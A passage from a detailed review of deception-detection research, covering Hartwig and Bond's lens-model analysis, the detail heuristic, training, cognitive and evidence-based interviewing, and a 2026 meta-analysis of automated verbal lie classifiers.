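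The model describes two relationships, between the cues and lying and between the cues and the judge's verdict. Researchers measure several cues for each speaker, such as the number of details and the pitch of the voice. They then make three calculations:

1. They find the weighted combination of cues that best predicts who is lying, and correlate its predictions with who actually lied. The result, R_Dec, measures how much information about lying the cues contain.
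2. They find the combination of the same cues that best predicts the judges' verdicts, and correlate its predictions with the actual verdicts. This gives R_Per, which measures how consistently the verdicts follow the cues.
3. They correlate the two sets of predictions with each other. This gives G, the match between how judges weight the cues and how they should weight them.

A correlation of 1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none. The accuracy of the judges, r_acc, is also a correlation, between their verdicts and the truth. The lens model equation connects all of these:

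r_acc = (R_Dec × R_Per × G) + C × √(1 − R_Dec²) × √(1 − R_Per²)

The second term accounts for anything the measured cues miss. C is the correlation between the errors of the two sets of predictions. It is above zero if judges pick up on a genuine sign of lying that the researchers did not measure. If C is zero, accuracy is just the product of the three correlations.

Hartwig and Bond estimated these quantities in the last of their four meta-analyses. From 59 samples with 3,428 speakers, they put R_Dec at 0.36. From 30 samples with 1,178 speakers and 3,497 judges, they put R_Per at 0.63. They took the typical accuracy, 0.21, from the 2006 meta-analysis. They could not calculate G from individual studies, so they assumed that C was zero and solved for it:

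G = 0.21 ÷ (0.36 × 0.63) = 0.93

Multiplying the three factors gives the observed accuracy, 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93 = 0.21. The lowest factor is R_Dec, the information in the cues. The table shows how much accuracy would improve if one factor changed while the others stayed the same.

| Change | Accuracy (r) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Judges weight the cues perfectly (G = 1) | 0.23 |
| Judges apply their weights with perfect consistency (R_Per = 1) | 0.33 |
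| Cues predict lying as well as they predict outcomes in other fields (R_Dec = 0.80) | 0.47 |

The 0.80 comes from Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 summary of 249 lens-model studies of other kinds of judgement. In those studies, R_Per averaged 0.81, the match 0.80 and accuracy 0.56. By this comparison, people who judge lies weight the cues at least as well as people who judge other things. They are much less accurate mainly because the cues are only weakly related to whether someone is lying.

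### Do judges rely on the wrong cues?

The other three meta-analyses examine cues one at a time. In the first, Hartwig and Bond collected 531 correlations between a cue and judgements of deception, from 153 samples with 4,638 speakers and 18,837 judges. Of the 66 cues studied in more than one sample, 41 were significantly related to the judgements. The table compares some of these correlations with the same cues' correlations with actual lying. Hartwig and Bond calculated the second set from the data behind the 2003 meta-analysis of cues. A positive number in the first set means that speakers who showed more of the cue were more likely to be judged liars, and in the second set that they were more likely to be lying.

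| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Ambivalent manner | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Plausible account | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Pleasant face | −0.44 | −0.05 |
| Uncertain words and voice | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Arm movements | 0.37 | −0.19 |
| Nervousness | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Looking away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

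In the second meta-analysis, Hartwig and Bond compared each cue's correlation with lying to its correlation with judgements, for all 57 cues that had enough data. Cues that were more strongly related to lying also tended to be more strongly related to judgements, with a correlation of 0.59 across the cues. Ignoring direction, the average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with judgements but only 0.09 with lying. The difference was significant for 22 cues, all of which were more closely related to judgements.

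So judges seem to be roughly right about which cues matter, but they treat those cues as much more reliable than they are. When Hartwig and Bond shrank the judgement correlations to allow for this general exaggeration, only one of the 22 differences remained significant. The remaining difference was for arm movements, which made speakers look deceptive although liars, if anything, moved their arms less. The evidence on liars' arm movements comes from only three studies, with 52 speakers.

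A weakness of the second meta-analysis is that its two sets of correlations came largely from different studies. For the third, Hartwig and Bond used 25 samples in which researchers had measured how the same cues related both to lying and to judgements. The two matched more closely in these samples, with a pooled correlation of 0.72, though individual samples ranged from −0.68 to 0.97. Judges tended to be more accurate where the match was closer, as the lens model predicts. But even the cue most closely related to lying in each sample had an average correlation with lying of only 0.39, while the cue most closely related to judgements had an average correlation with them of 0.61.

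Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and fail mainly because the cues are weak. The table gives some reason for caution about the first claim. Of the cues they report, seeming competent is the most strongly related to whether people are judged to be lying, but it is almost unrelated to whether they are. A pleasant face makes people look much more honest, though it is hardly related to whether they are. The tests found few significant mismatches, but they would easily miss real ones for cues that researchers have seldom studied, and the figure for competence and lying comes from only 90 speakers. The comparison also leaves out some cues that could mislead judges, because nobody had measured their relationship with lying. People with baby faces, for example, look more honest to judges (having a baby face correlates −0.37 with being judged a liar).

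Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, objects that lens-model research treats cues as independent. In practice, cues come in clusters, and judges respond to a speaker's overall demeanour. A judge might distrust a hesitant speaker who also looks away, without caring about the gaze itself. This criticism is fair for the cue-by-cue correlations but applies less to the lens model equation, because the formulas behind R_Dec and R_Per allow for overlap between cues.

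Demeanour also helps explain why verdicts are easier to predict than lies. Some people come across as confident and friendly whether or not they are telling the truth, and others always seem shifty. A judge who responds to these differences will give fairly predictable verdicts but learn little about who is lying. This fits Bond and DePaulo's finding that accuracy depends more on the speaker than on the judge's ability (cited in Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018, *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*).

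### How secure is the figure of 0.93?

The near-perfect match is the least secure number in the analysis because Hartwig and Bond inferred it rather than measured it. They note that the errors in the two sets of predictions might be slightly correlated. In lens-model studies of other judgements, this correlation, called C, probably averages between 0.02 and 0.06. If it is the same for lie detection, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86.

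The match also depends on how well the cues predict lying. In a larger meta-analysis three years later, the same researchers estimated that combinations of cues would correlate with lying at 0.42 on new statements. Using 0.42 instead of 0.36 lowers the match to 0.79, even if C is zero.

Another problem is that the accuracy of 0.21 measures something slightly different from the other figures. Bond and DePaulo calculated it by dividing the gap between judgements of truths and judgements of lies by how much judges differ from one another, whereas R_Dec and R_Per describe differences between speakers or statements. Most of the judgements were true-or-lie verdicts. Studies that calculated every term for the same judges and speakers would give a more secure estimate of G.

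Weak cues would still limit accuracy more than bad weighting even if the match were only 0.73 rather than 0.93. With a match of 0.73 and a C of 0.06, perfect weighting would raise accuracy from 0.21 to 0.27, while raising R_Dec to 0.80 with the same judges would raise it to about 0.40.

### Stated beliefs and actual judgements

These results seem to conflict with surveys in which people around the world name gaze as the best sign of lying. Eye contact was less closely related to people's judgements than most of the 66 cues were, and looking away was less closely related than 30 of them were. People seldom mention competence, ambivalence or a lack of spontaneity when researchers ask how to spot a liar, although all three are closely related to their judgements.

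Hartwig and Bond explain this by people's limited insight into their own thinking. When asked how liars behave, people may give a plausible theory, such as that guilt makes it hard to look someone in the eye. When they judge a speaker, they may respond to a general impression without knowing what produced it. The experiment in which observers overestimated a supposed liar's gaze aversion suggests that the theory may survive because people first decide that a speaker is lying and then remember the speaker looking away.

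The statistics may also understate how much people care about gaze. If nearly everyone in an experiment looks at the interviewer about equally often, gaze will hardly correlate with the verdicts, even if every judge would distrust someone who stared at the floor. In 12 samples where speakers deliberately acted out the supposed nonverbal signs of lying, doing so had a correlation of 0.38 with being judged deceptive, which suggests that the stereotype does influence judgements. So people may use the stereotype when a speaker fits it, but most speakers do not fit it closely enough for it to matter.

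Hartwig and Bond go further and argue that people's intuitions are more accurate than their stated beliefs, citing research on indirect lie detection. They suggest that people may have learned what honest accounts sound like from a lifetime of hearing them, and perhaps discover the truth about lies often enough to improve their intuitions. Vrij and colleagues doubt that everyday feedback is good enough for this.

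In *The focal account*, Street and Richardson explain the success of indirect questions differently. They propose that judges looking directly for lies consider many behaviours at once, and these can conflict. A speaker may seem to be thinking hard, which suggests a lie, but not seem tense, which suggests the truth. A judge asked about only one useful behaviour avoids this conflict. On this view, judges do not need unconscious knowledge of the right cues, because the researcher has chosen one for them.

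### How much of the channel gap does each explanation cover?

The weakness of visible cues is enough to explain why adding a picture to sound makes so little difference. On the bell-curve model described earlier, the adjusted accuracy of 50.4% for silent video corresponds to a d′ of about 0.02, and the 53.8% for audio to a d′ of about 0.19. Suppose that the picture and the soundtrack give a judge independent evidence, and that the judge combines them in the best possible way. The combined d′ would be:

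√(0.02² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.19

The judge would still be right about 53.8% of the time. The actual figure for video with sound is 54.0%, so there is no shortfall to attribute to distraction. If silent video is as uninformative to judges as the averages suggest, they can pay full attention to the words and still gain almost nothing from the picture.

Vrij and colleagues suggest that words might be more revealing than visible behaviour because liars and truth-tellers differ only in their strategies for what to say. Both want to look honest, so both try to suppress signs of nervousness and appear sincere. But liars hold back details that someone could check, and a judge who only watches misses this difference.

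It is harder to say why judges do so badly with silent video. Their accuracy there is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.04. If their verdicts are as predictable as usual (R_Per = 0.63), the lens model equation allows two very different explanations:

| Explanation | R_Dec | R_Per | G | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cues contain almost no information | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
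| Visible cues are informative but judges misuse them | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The small effects for individual visible cues favour the first explanation. But in the 2014 meta-analysis of cue combinations, formulas that relied more on visible behaviour did not predict lying significantly worse than formulas that relied more on words. If visible behaviour alone can predict lies that well, judges must be missing or misusing much of the information, and the stereotype could be part of the reason. The cues may also be too subtle to use in real time, since a judge sees a recording once, whereas researchers can replay it and count movements. Hartwig and Bond do not report the match separately for silent video, so we cannot tell from their overall figure how much each of these contributes.

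## Can judges do better by attending to words, asking questions or checking facts?

How to improve lie detection depends on why judges fail. If they overlook useful signs, telling them what to attend to should help. If statements contain few useful signs, judges need better evidence, which they might get by asking the speaker different questions or by checking facts. Researchers have tried all three approaches, and the gains range from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points.

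### Judging only how detailed a statement is

Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, had judges rely only on how detailed a statement was. They reasoned that people struggle to combine many weak and conflicting cues into one verdict, and would do better using the single best cue. They chose detail because truthful accounts tend to contain more of it than lies.

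The first three of their nine studies used 64 handwritten statements in which students described what they had been doing on campus for the last 15 minutes. Half were true. The others came from students who had just staged the theft of an exam and pretended their visit had been ordinary. Some judges rated how truthful each statement was, using any signs they liked. Others rated only how detailed it was, or only how verifiable it was, meaning how far it described things that a camera, a card payment or a witness could confirm.

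The second and third studies had 338 judges in total. On a scale from −100 to 100, judges who rated truthfulness gave truths an average of 27 and lies an average of 25, so they could hardly tell truths from lies. Judges who rated detail gave truths an average of 37 and lies 15, and those who rated verifiability gave truths 39 and lies 17.

Verschuere and colleagues report effect sizes of 1.11 for detail and 1.05 for verifiability. They divided the average gap between each judge's ratings of truths and lies by the standard deviation of that gap, which gives larger effects than Bond and DePaulo's preferred method. Dividing by the spread of the ratings themselves gives about 0.79 for detail and 0.91 for verifiability. Both are still around twice the 0.42 that Bond and DePaulo found for judges who listened to audio.

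The researchers averaged all the judges' ratings of each statement and classified the statement as true if the average passed a cut-off. They chose the cut-off in one study and tested it in the other. Ratings of detail classified 65% to 67% of statements correctly, ratings of verifiability 69% to 70%, and ratings of truthfulness 50% to 52%. A single judge would probably do worse, because averaging cancels out individual errors. Both studies used the same 64 statements, so the cut-off was tested with new judges but not with new statements.

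The later studies did use new statements. In one, 192 judges read German transcripts of interviews with people who claimed to have looked for a woman at a bus stop. Judges who rated detail again separated truths from lies (d = 0.75), but those who rated truthfulness did not (d = 0.01). In another, ratings of detail separated truths from lies about equally well whether or not the judges knew that the purpose was to detect lies.

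The sixth study used the method in live interviews and added a decision rule. Four interviewers questioned 44 people, rated the detail of each account from 0 to 10, and considered it truthful if they gave it 6 or more. They classified 91% of the truthful accounts and 67% of the lies correctly, or 79% of all the accounts. This is the highest accuracy in the nine studies, but with only 44 accounts, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. All the interviewers used the rule, so the study cannot show how much it helped.

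The rule works only with a good cue. When 171 judges watched videos and rated either detail or gaze aversion, ratings of detail separated truths from lies very well (d = 1.73), while ratings of gaze aversion barely did (d = 0.21). Adding other cues to detail made judges less accurate. In the last two studies, some judges rated only detail before giving a verdict, while others also rated emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. In the first of these studies, judges who rated only detail were right 58.9% of the time, against 54.3% for those who rated all four cues. In the second, with 405 judges, the figures were 66.4% and 59.1%.

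These results are hard to reconcile with Hartwig and Bond's estimate that judges already weight cues almost as well as they could. One likely reason is that alibis are unusually well suited to judging by detail. Trained coders found many more details in the truthful German interviews than in the deceptive ones (d = 0.96), about three times the 0.30 in the 2003 meta-analysis. Judges who divide their attention among many cues lose very little accuracy when all the cues are weak, but a lot when one is that strong.

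### Does a misleading manner spoil the rule?

Judges who can see the speaker may find it hard to attend only to detail. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) tested this with recordings of the live interviews in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*. In their first experiment, 109 people judged 12 statements on video or as transcripts. Those who followed the rule of six were right 60.9% of the time, and those who judged freely 52.6%. Accuracy was 58.2% with transcripts and 55.1% with video, but the experiment was too small to show whether that difference is real. Of the 24 people who applied the rule to videos, ten still mentioned a nonverbal cue when the researchers asked what they had relied on.

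For the next two experiments, Lob and colleagues picked a set of clips in which gaze was misleading and a comparison set. In the misleading set, truth-tellers looked away from the interviewer 80% of the time and liars only 29%. In the comparison set, both looked away about 55% of the time. The third experiment also had a group who followed a rule based on gaze instead of detail.

| Experiment and method | Accuracy with ordinary gaze | Accuracy with misleading gaze |
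|---|---|---|
| Second, detail rule | 83.5% | 59.5% |
| Second, free judgement | 57.1% | 56.8% |
| Third, detail rule | 79.3% | 68.0% |
| Third, free judgement | about 58% | 39.4% |
| Third, gaze rule | 52.2% | 19.0% |

In the second experiment, misleading gaze eliminated the benefit of the detail rule. In the third, judges who used the rule were still almost 29 percentage points more accurate than those who judged freely. Most of this difference comes from the people who judged freely. Although the clips were the same, they were right 56.8% of the time in the second experiment and 39.4% in the third, a gap too large to put down to chance. The accuracy of people using the rule differed by less than 9 points, which could easily be chance.

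Lob and colleagues conclude that the rule reduces the harm from a misleading manner without removing it. However, the truths and lies in their misleading clips also differed less in detail. The original interviewers had rated the detail of truths and lies at 6.5 and 4.5 on average in the misleading set, and at 7 and 3 in the comparison set. With only half the difference in detail, judges would probably have done worse on the misleading set even if they had never looked at the speaker's eyes. Each set also had only four truths and four lies. Lob and colleagues suggest using actors or avatars in future, so that researchers can change the gaze and keep the words the same.

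### When detail misleads

None of the liars in these experiments knew that interviewers would judge them by the amount of detail. A liar who knows this can add more. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2021), a meta-analysis of research on verifiable details, found that such details separated truths from lies less well when speakers had an incentive to appear credible. One would expect this if motivated liars add detail to their stories, though motivated truth-tellers may change theirs too.

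Details that someone could check are harder to fake. A liar can safely invent a man with a wet dog, but claiming to have paid by card in a particular shop is risky, provided the liar believes someone may look for the payment.

The rule can also fail when an honest person has little to tell. Someone who spent the evening asleep cannot describe it in detail and would probably score below six. Lob and colleagues call the threshold of six an informed guess that splits the scale in half, so it may need adjusting where honest accounts are usually shorter or longer. For example, in a workplace where people normally answer questions in one line, judges using the rule would classify almost everyone as lying.

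Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only accounts of past events, from people able and willing to describe them. Judges may need other cues for opinions and plans. The researchers also told the liars to lie, and they want to see the rule tested on lies that people choose to tell and on lies with serious consequences.

### Does training help?

The detail rule takes a minute to explain. Most training programmes teach more cues and take longer, but their average effect is small. Hauch and colleagues (2014) pooled 30 studies (3,614 participants) that compared trained and untrained judges. Training improved accuracy by an average g of 0.33 (g is d corrected for small samples). Participants judged about 20 statements each. If their scores varied as much as is typical for a test of that length, training added about 3 correct judgements per hundred.

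The results behind the average ranged from programmes that made judges clearly worse (−0.67) to one that helped a great deal (1.42). They depended partly on what the programme taught.

| Content of the training | Studies | g |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on whether verdicts were correct | 4 | 0.19 |
| Visible behaviour, voice or both | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of approaches | 9 | 0.34 |
| Verbal content | 7 | 0.65 |

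Training in verbal content might therefore add 6 or 7 correct judgements per hundred. Hauch and colleagues suggest that feedback does little because judges learn whether they were wrong but not which sign misled them. Programmes of 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect. Gains were also larger in published studies than in unpublished ones (0.37 against 0.20), so the true average may be lower than 0.33.

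Only 11 of the studies reported accuracy on truths and lies separately. In these, training helped judges catch lies (0.42) but not recognise truths (0.06). Levine argues that training mostly makes people more cynical. He cites earlier pooled figures in which accuracy with training rose from 49% to 55% on lies but fell from 58% to 56% on truths.

Trained judges seem to become slightly better at telling lies from truths, as well as more suspicious. Suspicion alone would lower their accuracy on truths about as much as it raised their accuracy on lies. But in Levine's figures the average of the two accuracies rises by 2 points, and in the newer meta-analysis judges improved on lies without getting worse on truths.

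The pattern also depends on what the programmes teach people to look for, which is usually signs of lying. Accuracy on truths improved considerably (0.78) in the four studies that taught signs of truth instead, but did not improve (−0.05) in the six that taught signs of lying. All the programmes that taught signs of truth used verbal content, so the pooled results cannot be used to separate the benefit of looking for truth from the benefit of attending to words. The results fit the finding by Bogaard and colleagues that people who know more about verbal cues rate truths as more credible but do not rate lies as less credible.

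A trained group may also do better just because its members pay closer attention. To test this, Levine and his co-workers ran a series of experiments, published in 2005, in which some judges received placebo training that taught them to look for cues unrelated to lying. In the first experiment, the placebo group did best and the group trained in supposedly valid cues did worst. The researchers then checked the recordings and found that three of the four supposedly valid cues pointed in the opposite direction from earlier research. All the statements came from only two speakers, whose personal habits could easily have caused this.

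The researchers also trained judges in cues they had found in the test recordings themselves. These judges were 58% accurate, compared with 50% for untrained judges, but judges given placebo training reached 56%. Both kinds of training made judges call more statements lies.

The detail rule passed a similar test in the third experiment by Lob and colleagues. The gaze rule was in effect a placebo, because it gave judges a task and a threshold but no useful information. On the clips with ordinary gaze, judges who followed the gaze rule were right 52% of the time, compared with 79% for those who followed the detail rule. Having a rule to follow cannot explain that difference, since both groups had one.

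### Asking harder questions

Training can only help judges use signs that a statement already contains, but interviewers can also try to make liars produce more of them. The cognitive approach does this by exploiting the mental effort that lying often requires. A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent with anything the listener might know, and remember what they have already said. If the interviewer makes the interview harder, the liar should have less mental capacity to spare than someone who is only remembering.

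The approach uses three techniques. An interviewer can add mental load, for example by asking for the story in reverse order or requiring steady eye contact. The interviewer can also encourage the speaker to say more, which lets a truth-teller add things they left out but requires a liar to keep inventing. Finally, the interviewer can ask unexpected questions, so that a liar can't rely on prepared answers.

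Vrij, Granhag and Porter, in *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Nonverbal and Verbal Lie Detection*, explain why these techniques target effort rather than nervousness. They know of no question that reliably makes liars more anxious than honest people, but an interviewer can give both the same extra task and see who copes worse.

In one experiment, pairs of people were interviewed separately about having lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had eaten there, and the others had only agreed to say they had. All the pairs had time to prepare. When asked predictable questions, such as what they had done there, the two partners gave answers that overlapped about as much in lying pairs as in truthful ones. The interviewer then asked which of them had finished eating first and where the nearest other diners had sat, and had them draw the layout of the room. By comparing the partners' answers and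 drawings, the researchers correctly classified up to 80% of the pairs, with the drawings working best.

Drawings also helped in an experiment with single speakers. Thirty-one people collected a decoder from one agent and took it to another, and 16 of them then lied about where they had received it and from whom. When the researchers asked for a sketch of the place, 12 of the 15 truth-tellers included the agent who had given them the decoder, but only 2 of the 16 liars drew the agent they claimed to have met. In spoken descriptions, 8 truth-tellers and 2 liars mentioned the agent. Liars may forget to put a person in an imagined place, or may leave the person out to avoid questions about them.

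Liars often describe something that really happened at another time instead of inventing a story. A burglar who claims he was at the gym can describe its layout and equipment if he goes there every week. Vrij and colleagues therefore recommend asking about the particular evening, for instance which instructor was working.

Judging whether people are lying about their opinions requires a different method, because they have few events to describe. In the devil's advocate technique, the interviewer asks for reasons supporting the speaker's stated view and then for reasons against it. People usually have more to say for what they believe, so truth-tellers give longer and more convincing answers to the first question than to the second. Liars do not show this difference clearly. In one experiment, comparing the two answers correctly identified 86% of truth-tellers and 79% of liars.

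These percentages measure how well researchers could sort the answers after collecting them, often by comparing them with a second set. They do not show how often someone conducting or watching the interview would be right.

### How much does the cognitive approach improve accuracy?

Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled research on the three techniques of the cognitive approach. In the 14 studies that directly compared this approach with standard interviewing, total accuracy was 71% with it and 56% without it. Accuracy was 67% and 57% for truths alone, and 67% and 47% for lies alone. Total accuracy cannot be 71% if accuracy is 67% for both truths and lies, so these figures must come from partly different sets of studies.

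Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, reanalysed the same data and found a much smaller advantage. They object mainly that the 2017 meta-analysis mixed people's verdicts with classifications by statistical formulas. Hartwig and Bond's results for combinations of cues show that formulas do better than people even after ordinary interviews, so the two need separate averages. Levine and colleagues also found that accuracy in the comparison groups was unusually low, which would make any alternative look good, and that the least reliable data gave the strongest support for the cognitive approach.

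Vrij, Fisher and Blank reject all three criticisms in *A re-analysis that supports our main results* (2017), which appeared online before the critique was published in print. They say that the supposed link between unreliable data and high accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and that whether a comparison group is unusual depends on the benchmark. They also point out that both sides find a modest improvement. That fairly describes the remaining disagreement, although a 15-point advantage would not usually count as modest in this field.

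Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) looked only at human observers in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*. According to ZME Science's *How to spot a liar*, they reviewed 23 studies with nearly 3,000 participants. Average accuracy was 60%, or 55% after correcting for publication bias. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure was 49% to 61%, so the cognitive approach may give observers no advantage over guessing.

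The average combines two groups of observers with very different accuracy. Those who did not know what to look for were right 52% of the time, while those the researchers had told which cues to focus on were right 76% of the time. This agrees with the results for the detail rule. Better questions may draw out more evidence, but most people will not notice it without guidance.

The 76% figure is still uncertain. Mac Giolla and Luke report signs of publication bias and large differences between studies, and they found little research on how liars can defeat the method. For example, a liar who expects to be asked to draw the restaurant can visit it first. Researchers who choose the cues also know which ones did well in earlier experiments with similar interviews, while an interviewer facing a new kind of lie may not know which cues to use.

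### Withholding a known fact

An interviewer who already knows something about the events can test a story more directly, using a method called strategic use of evidence. It relies on the fact that innocent people generally want the interviewer to learn what they did, while guilty people want to conceal it and so tend to leave out or deny anything that connects them to the crime.

Vrij and colleagues illustrate the method with a theft in a bookshop. A man leaves his briefcase on top of a box of stationery, and when he comes back his wallet is missing from it. The police find another customer's fingerprints on the briefcase. That customer may be the thief, or may have moved the briefcase to look in the box. The table shows how an interview might go if the police don't mention the fingerprints until the end.

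| What the interviewer does | What an innocent customer might answer | What the thief might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a full account of the visit | Looked for envelopes, moved a briefcase off the box, bought a pad and left | Looked at some novels and left |
| Asks about the stationery and whether the customer touched anyone's belongings | Touched only the briefcase | Never went near the stationery and touched nothing |
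| Reveals the fingerprints and asks for an explanation | Has already explained them | Has to change the story or deny the evidence |

The order of the steps is essential. If the interviewer begins with the fingerprints, the thief can say that the briefcase was in the way, and this account will sound the same as an innocent customer's. An innocent customer may forget to mention the briefcase at first, so the second step, asking about it indirectly, gives them a chance to remember. It also rules out the easiest excuses before the thief knows to make them.

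Hartwig and colleagues tested the method in 2006 with Swedish police trainees and a similar staged theft. Trainees who had learned the method were right about 85.4% of the suspects, compared with 56.1% for those who interviewed in their own way. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and the difference was larger when the interviewer had learned the method.

A contradiction still does not prove guilt. Suppose half of all thieves deny touching the briefcase, and 5% of innocent customers also deny it because they have forgotten. If half the people interviewed are thieves, 91% of those who deny it are guilty. If only one in ten is a thief, the figure drops to 53%. Admitting it does not clear anyone either, because the other half of the thieves admit it too.

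In a newer version, the interviewer reveals the evidence gradually. BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar, according to the new science* describes this "Shift-of-Strategy" approach, proposed by the psychologists Timothy Luke and Pär Anders Granhag. The interviewer asks what happened, presents one fact that conflicts with the answer, and watches how the person accounts for it, without accusing them of lying. Someone who keeps revising their story to fit new facts is probably concealing something, though an honest person may also revise a mistaken memory.

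Both versions require the interviewer to know a fact without the speaker realising that the interviewer knows it. Without such a fact, an interviewer can still ask for details that someone could check later.

### How people discover lies in daily life

Outside the laboratory, people seem to catch most lies through information that judges in a typical experiment don't have. Park and colleagues (2002) asked American college students to recall a lie someone had told them and describe how they found out. The students mostly mentioned information from other people, physical evidence and confessions. They usually discovered the lie some time after hearing it, and rarely from how the liar had behaved while telling it.

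Sanchez points out that this is possible because people in daily life often have time to look for evidence and ask others, and can learn what a speaker stood to gain from lying. The 54% accuracy of judges in experiments is therefore a poor guide to how often people eventually discover lies.

The students in the recall study could describe only lies they had discovered, so the study shows how people found those lies but not what share of all lies they find. People may also remember a dramatic discovery, such as a partner's confession, better than a small lie they saw through at once. Even so, if watching behaviour were a common way to catch serious lies, more of the students should have remembered doing it.

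### Judging content in context

In his truth-default theory of lie detection, Levine gives more weight to what people say and the situation they say it in than to behaviour that might reveal emotion or mental effort. The claim "I worked late on Thursday" contains nothing suspicious, but someone can easily judge it if they know that the office was closed that day or that the speaker has a reason to hide where they were.

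Using context is different from scoring the content of a statement. A coder who counts details doesn't need to know anything about the speaker's office, and would give the claim the same score whether or not the building was open. A judge who uses context compares the claim with what was possible, what usually happens in that situation and what the speaker might want. Levine (2014), in *Active Deception Detection*, recommends gathering information to check what someone says, asking questions that prompt useful signs of whether the person is lying, and encouraging the person to admit the truth.

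Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), a summary of that article, contrasts this with passively observing the speaker. Context can also mislead, because a judge with mistaken or irrelevant background knowledge could become more confident without becoming more accurate. Motives are a particular risk, since an innocent person may have as much to gain from a crime as the person who committed it.

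Levine also cites a field experiment that Ormerod and Dando published in 2014. Security agents at international airports received two weeks of training, either in spotting suspicious behaviour or in an active method that focused on what passengers said. The researchers sent mock passengers with false stories through security. Agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, while those who used the active method caught about two thirds.

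These figures are shares of lies caught, so they are not comparable with an accuracy of 54%. A full comparison of the methods would also require knowing how many honest passengers each group of agents stopped. But the experiment was much closer to actual security work than a test in which half of all the statements are lies, because the mock passengers were mixed in with ordinary travellers at a real airport and the agents did not know who they were.

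## How well do computers detect lies from words alone?

On average, programs that classify transcripts label about 74% of statements correctly, compared with 54% for human judges, but they do worse on statements from a new source. The programs use only the words, so a speaker's nervous manner can't affect the result. Their accuracy therefore gives some idea of how much information about lying the words contain, whether or not people use it.

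### How the software works

Researchers start with statements they have labelled as true or false. Some ask people to write one honest and one invented account. Others collect existing texts, such as online reviews or court transcripts.

They then turn each text into numbers. The simplest way is to count words. The program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, for example, calculates the share of a text's words that fall into each of many categories. In the earlier statement about a stolen bag, 7 of the 61 words are "I", "me" or "my", so the program would record about 11% for first-person singular pronouns. Newer methods use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network produces from a text, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings.

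Next, researchers train a classifier, a formula that predicts from these numbers whether a statement is a lie. During training, a computer adjusts the formula until its predictions fit the labelled statements as well as possible. Because the formula will also fit chance patterns in those statements, researchers have to test it on other statements. In cross-validation, they might split a dataset into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used as the test. A dataset that other people collected, perhaps on another topic, is a harder test.

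### The 2026 meta-analysis

Loconte, Festor and colleagues published the largest review of this research, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, in October 2026. They found 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers and pooled the 3,653 that had usable accuracy figures, which had been tested on 97 datasets. Average accuracy, adjusted to an equal number of truths and lies, was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%).

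On the bell-curve model, this corresponds to a d of about 1.3, compared with a d′ of 0.24 for human judges. Most of the classifiers assessed different statements from the human judges, but some research has compared the two on the same kind of material. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* cites a study of interview transcripts in which untrained judges were 54.7% accurate and experts 59.4%. Classifiers reached 69.4% with features chosen from theory and 77.3% with features chosen from the data. So the words in those interviews contained information that the judges failed to use.

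Counting one kind of word at a time is much less accurate. In 2015 Hauch and colleagues pooled research on linguistic cues that computers can count and found an effect of 0.26. Loconte and colleagues convert this to an accuracy of 55.2%, about the same as human judges. Loconte's group suggests that newer classifiers do better partly because they combine many cues, as Hartwig and Bond's formulas did.

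Classifiers made poor use of the base rate. In datasets where 90% of the statements belonged to one class, such as truths, they averaged 83.6% accuracy. Always choosing that class would have been 90% accurate.

Loconte and colleagues also estimated how accuracy varied with the researchers' choices:

| Choice | Compared with | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Word categories and similar features | +1.5 |
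| Transformer models such as BERT | Older statistical models | +3.5 |
| Large language models | Older statistical models | −1.2 |
| Testing on a different dataset | Cross-validation | −4.7 |
| Speakers told to lie, statements not checkable | Statements that researchers could verify | +5.7 |
| Online experiments | Offline experiments | +18.5 |

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind modern language models. Researchers usually fine-tuned the smaller transformers, which means they trained them further on labelled truths and lies. They mostly asked the large language models for a verdict without training them further. We therefore can't infer much from the comparison about how well a large model would do after similar training. Only 12 reports tested large language models, and the review covers work only up to the end of 2025.

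The statistical model does not account for differences between classifiers within the same report, so its margins of error for these comparisons are probably too narrow, and a difference of 1.2 points may not be real. It is safer to conclude that large language models had not brought a clear improvement.

The predicted accuracy for offline experiments, which most resemble traditional lie-detection studies, was only 62.0%. That estimate is very uncertain (45.4% to 75.6%), but it suggests that the overall average is a poor guide to how well classifiers would do on the statements that human judges usually assess. Loconte and colleagues suggest that classifiers do better in online experiments because these provide more training data.

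### Are the labels right?

A classifier is only as reliable as the true or false labels on the statements it learns from. In 12.46% of the reports, researchers could verify whether the statements were true, for example because speakers described a video that the researchers also had. In another 38.06%, researchers told people to lie or be honest but could not check whether they complied. People told to lie may include real events, and people told to be honest may embellish. About 26% of the reports inferred the labels, sometimes only from a reader's impression that a text was false.

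Inferred labels also led to the strangest result in the meta-analysis. For datasets with the least reliable labels, the statistical model predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, which is so low that reversing a classifier's answers would make it an excellent lie detector. Loconte and colleagues warn that almost all of these datasets consist of texts found online, so they can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the source. The other differences in the table could have similar but probably less severe problems.

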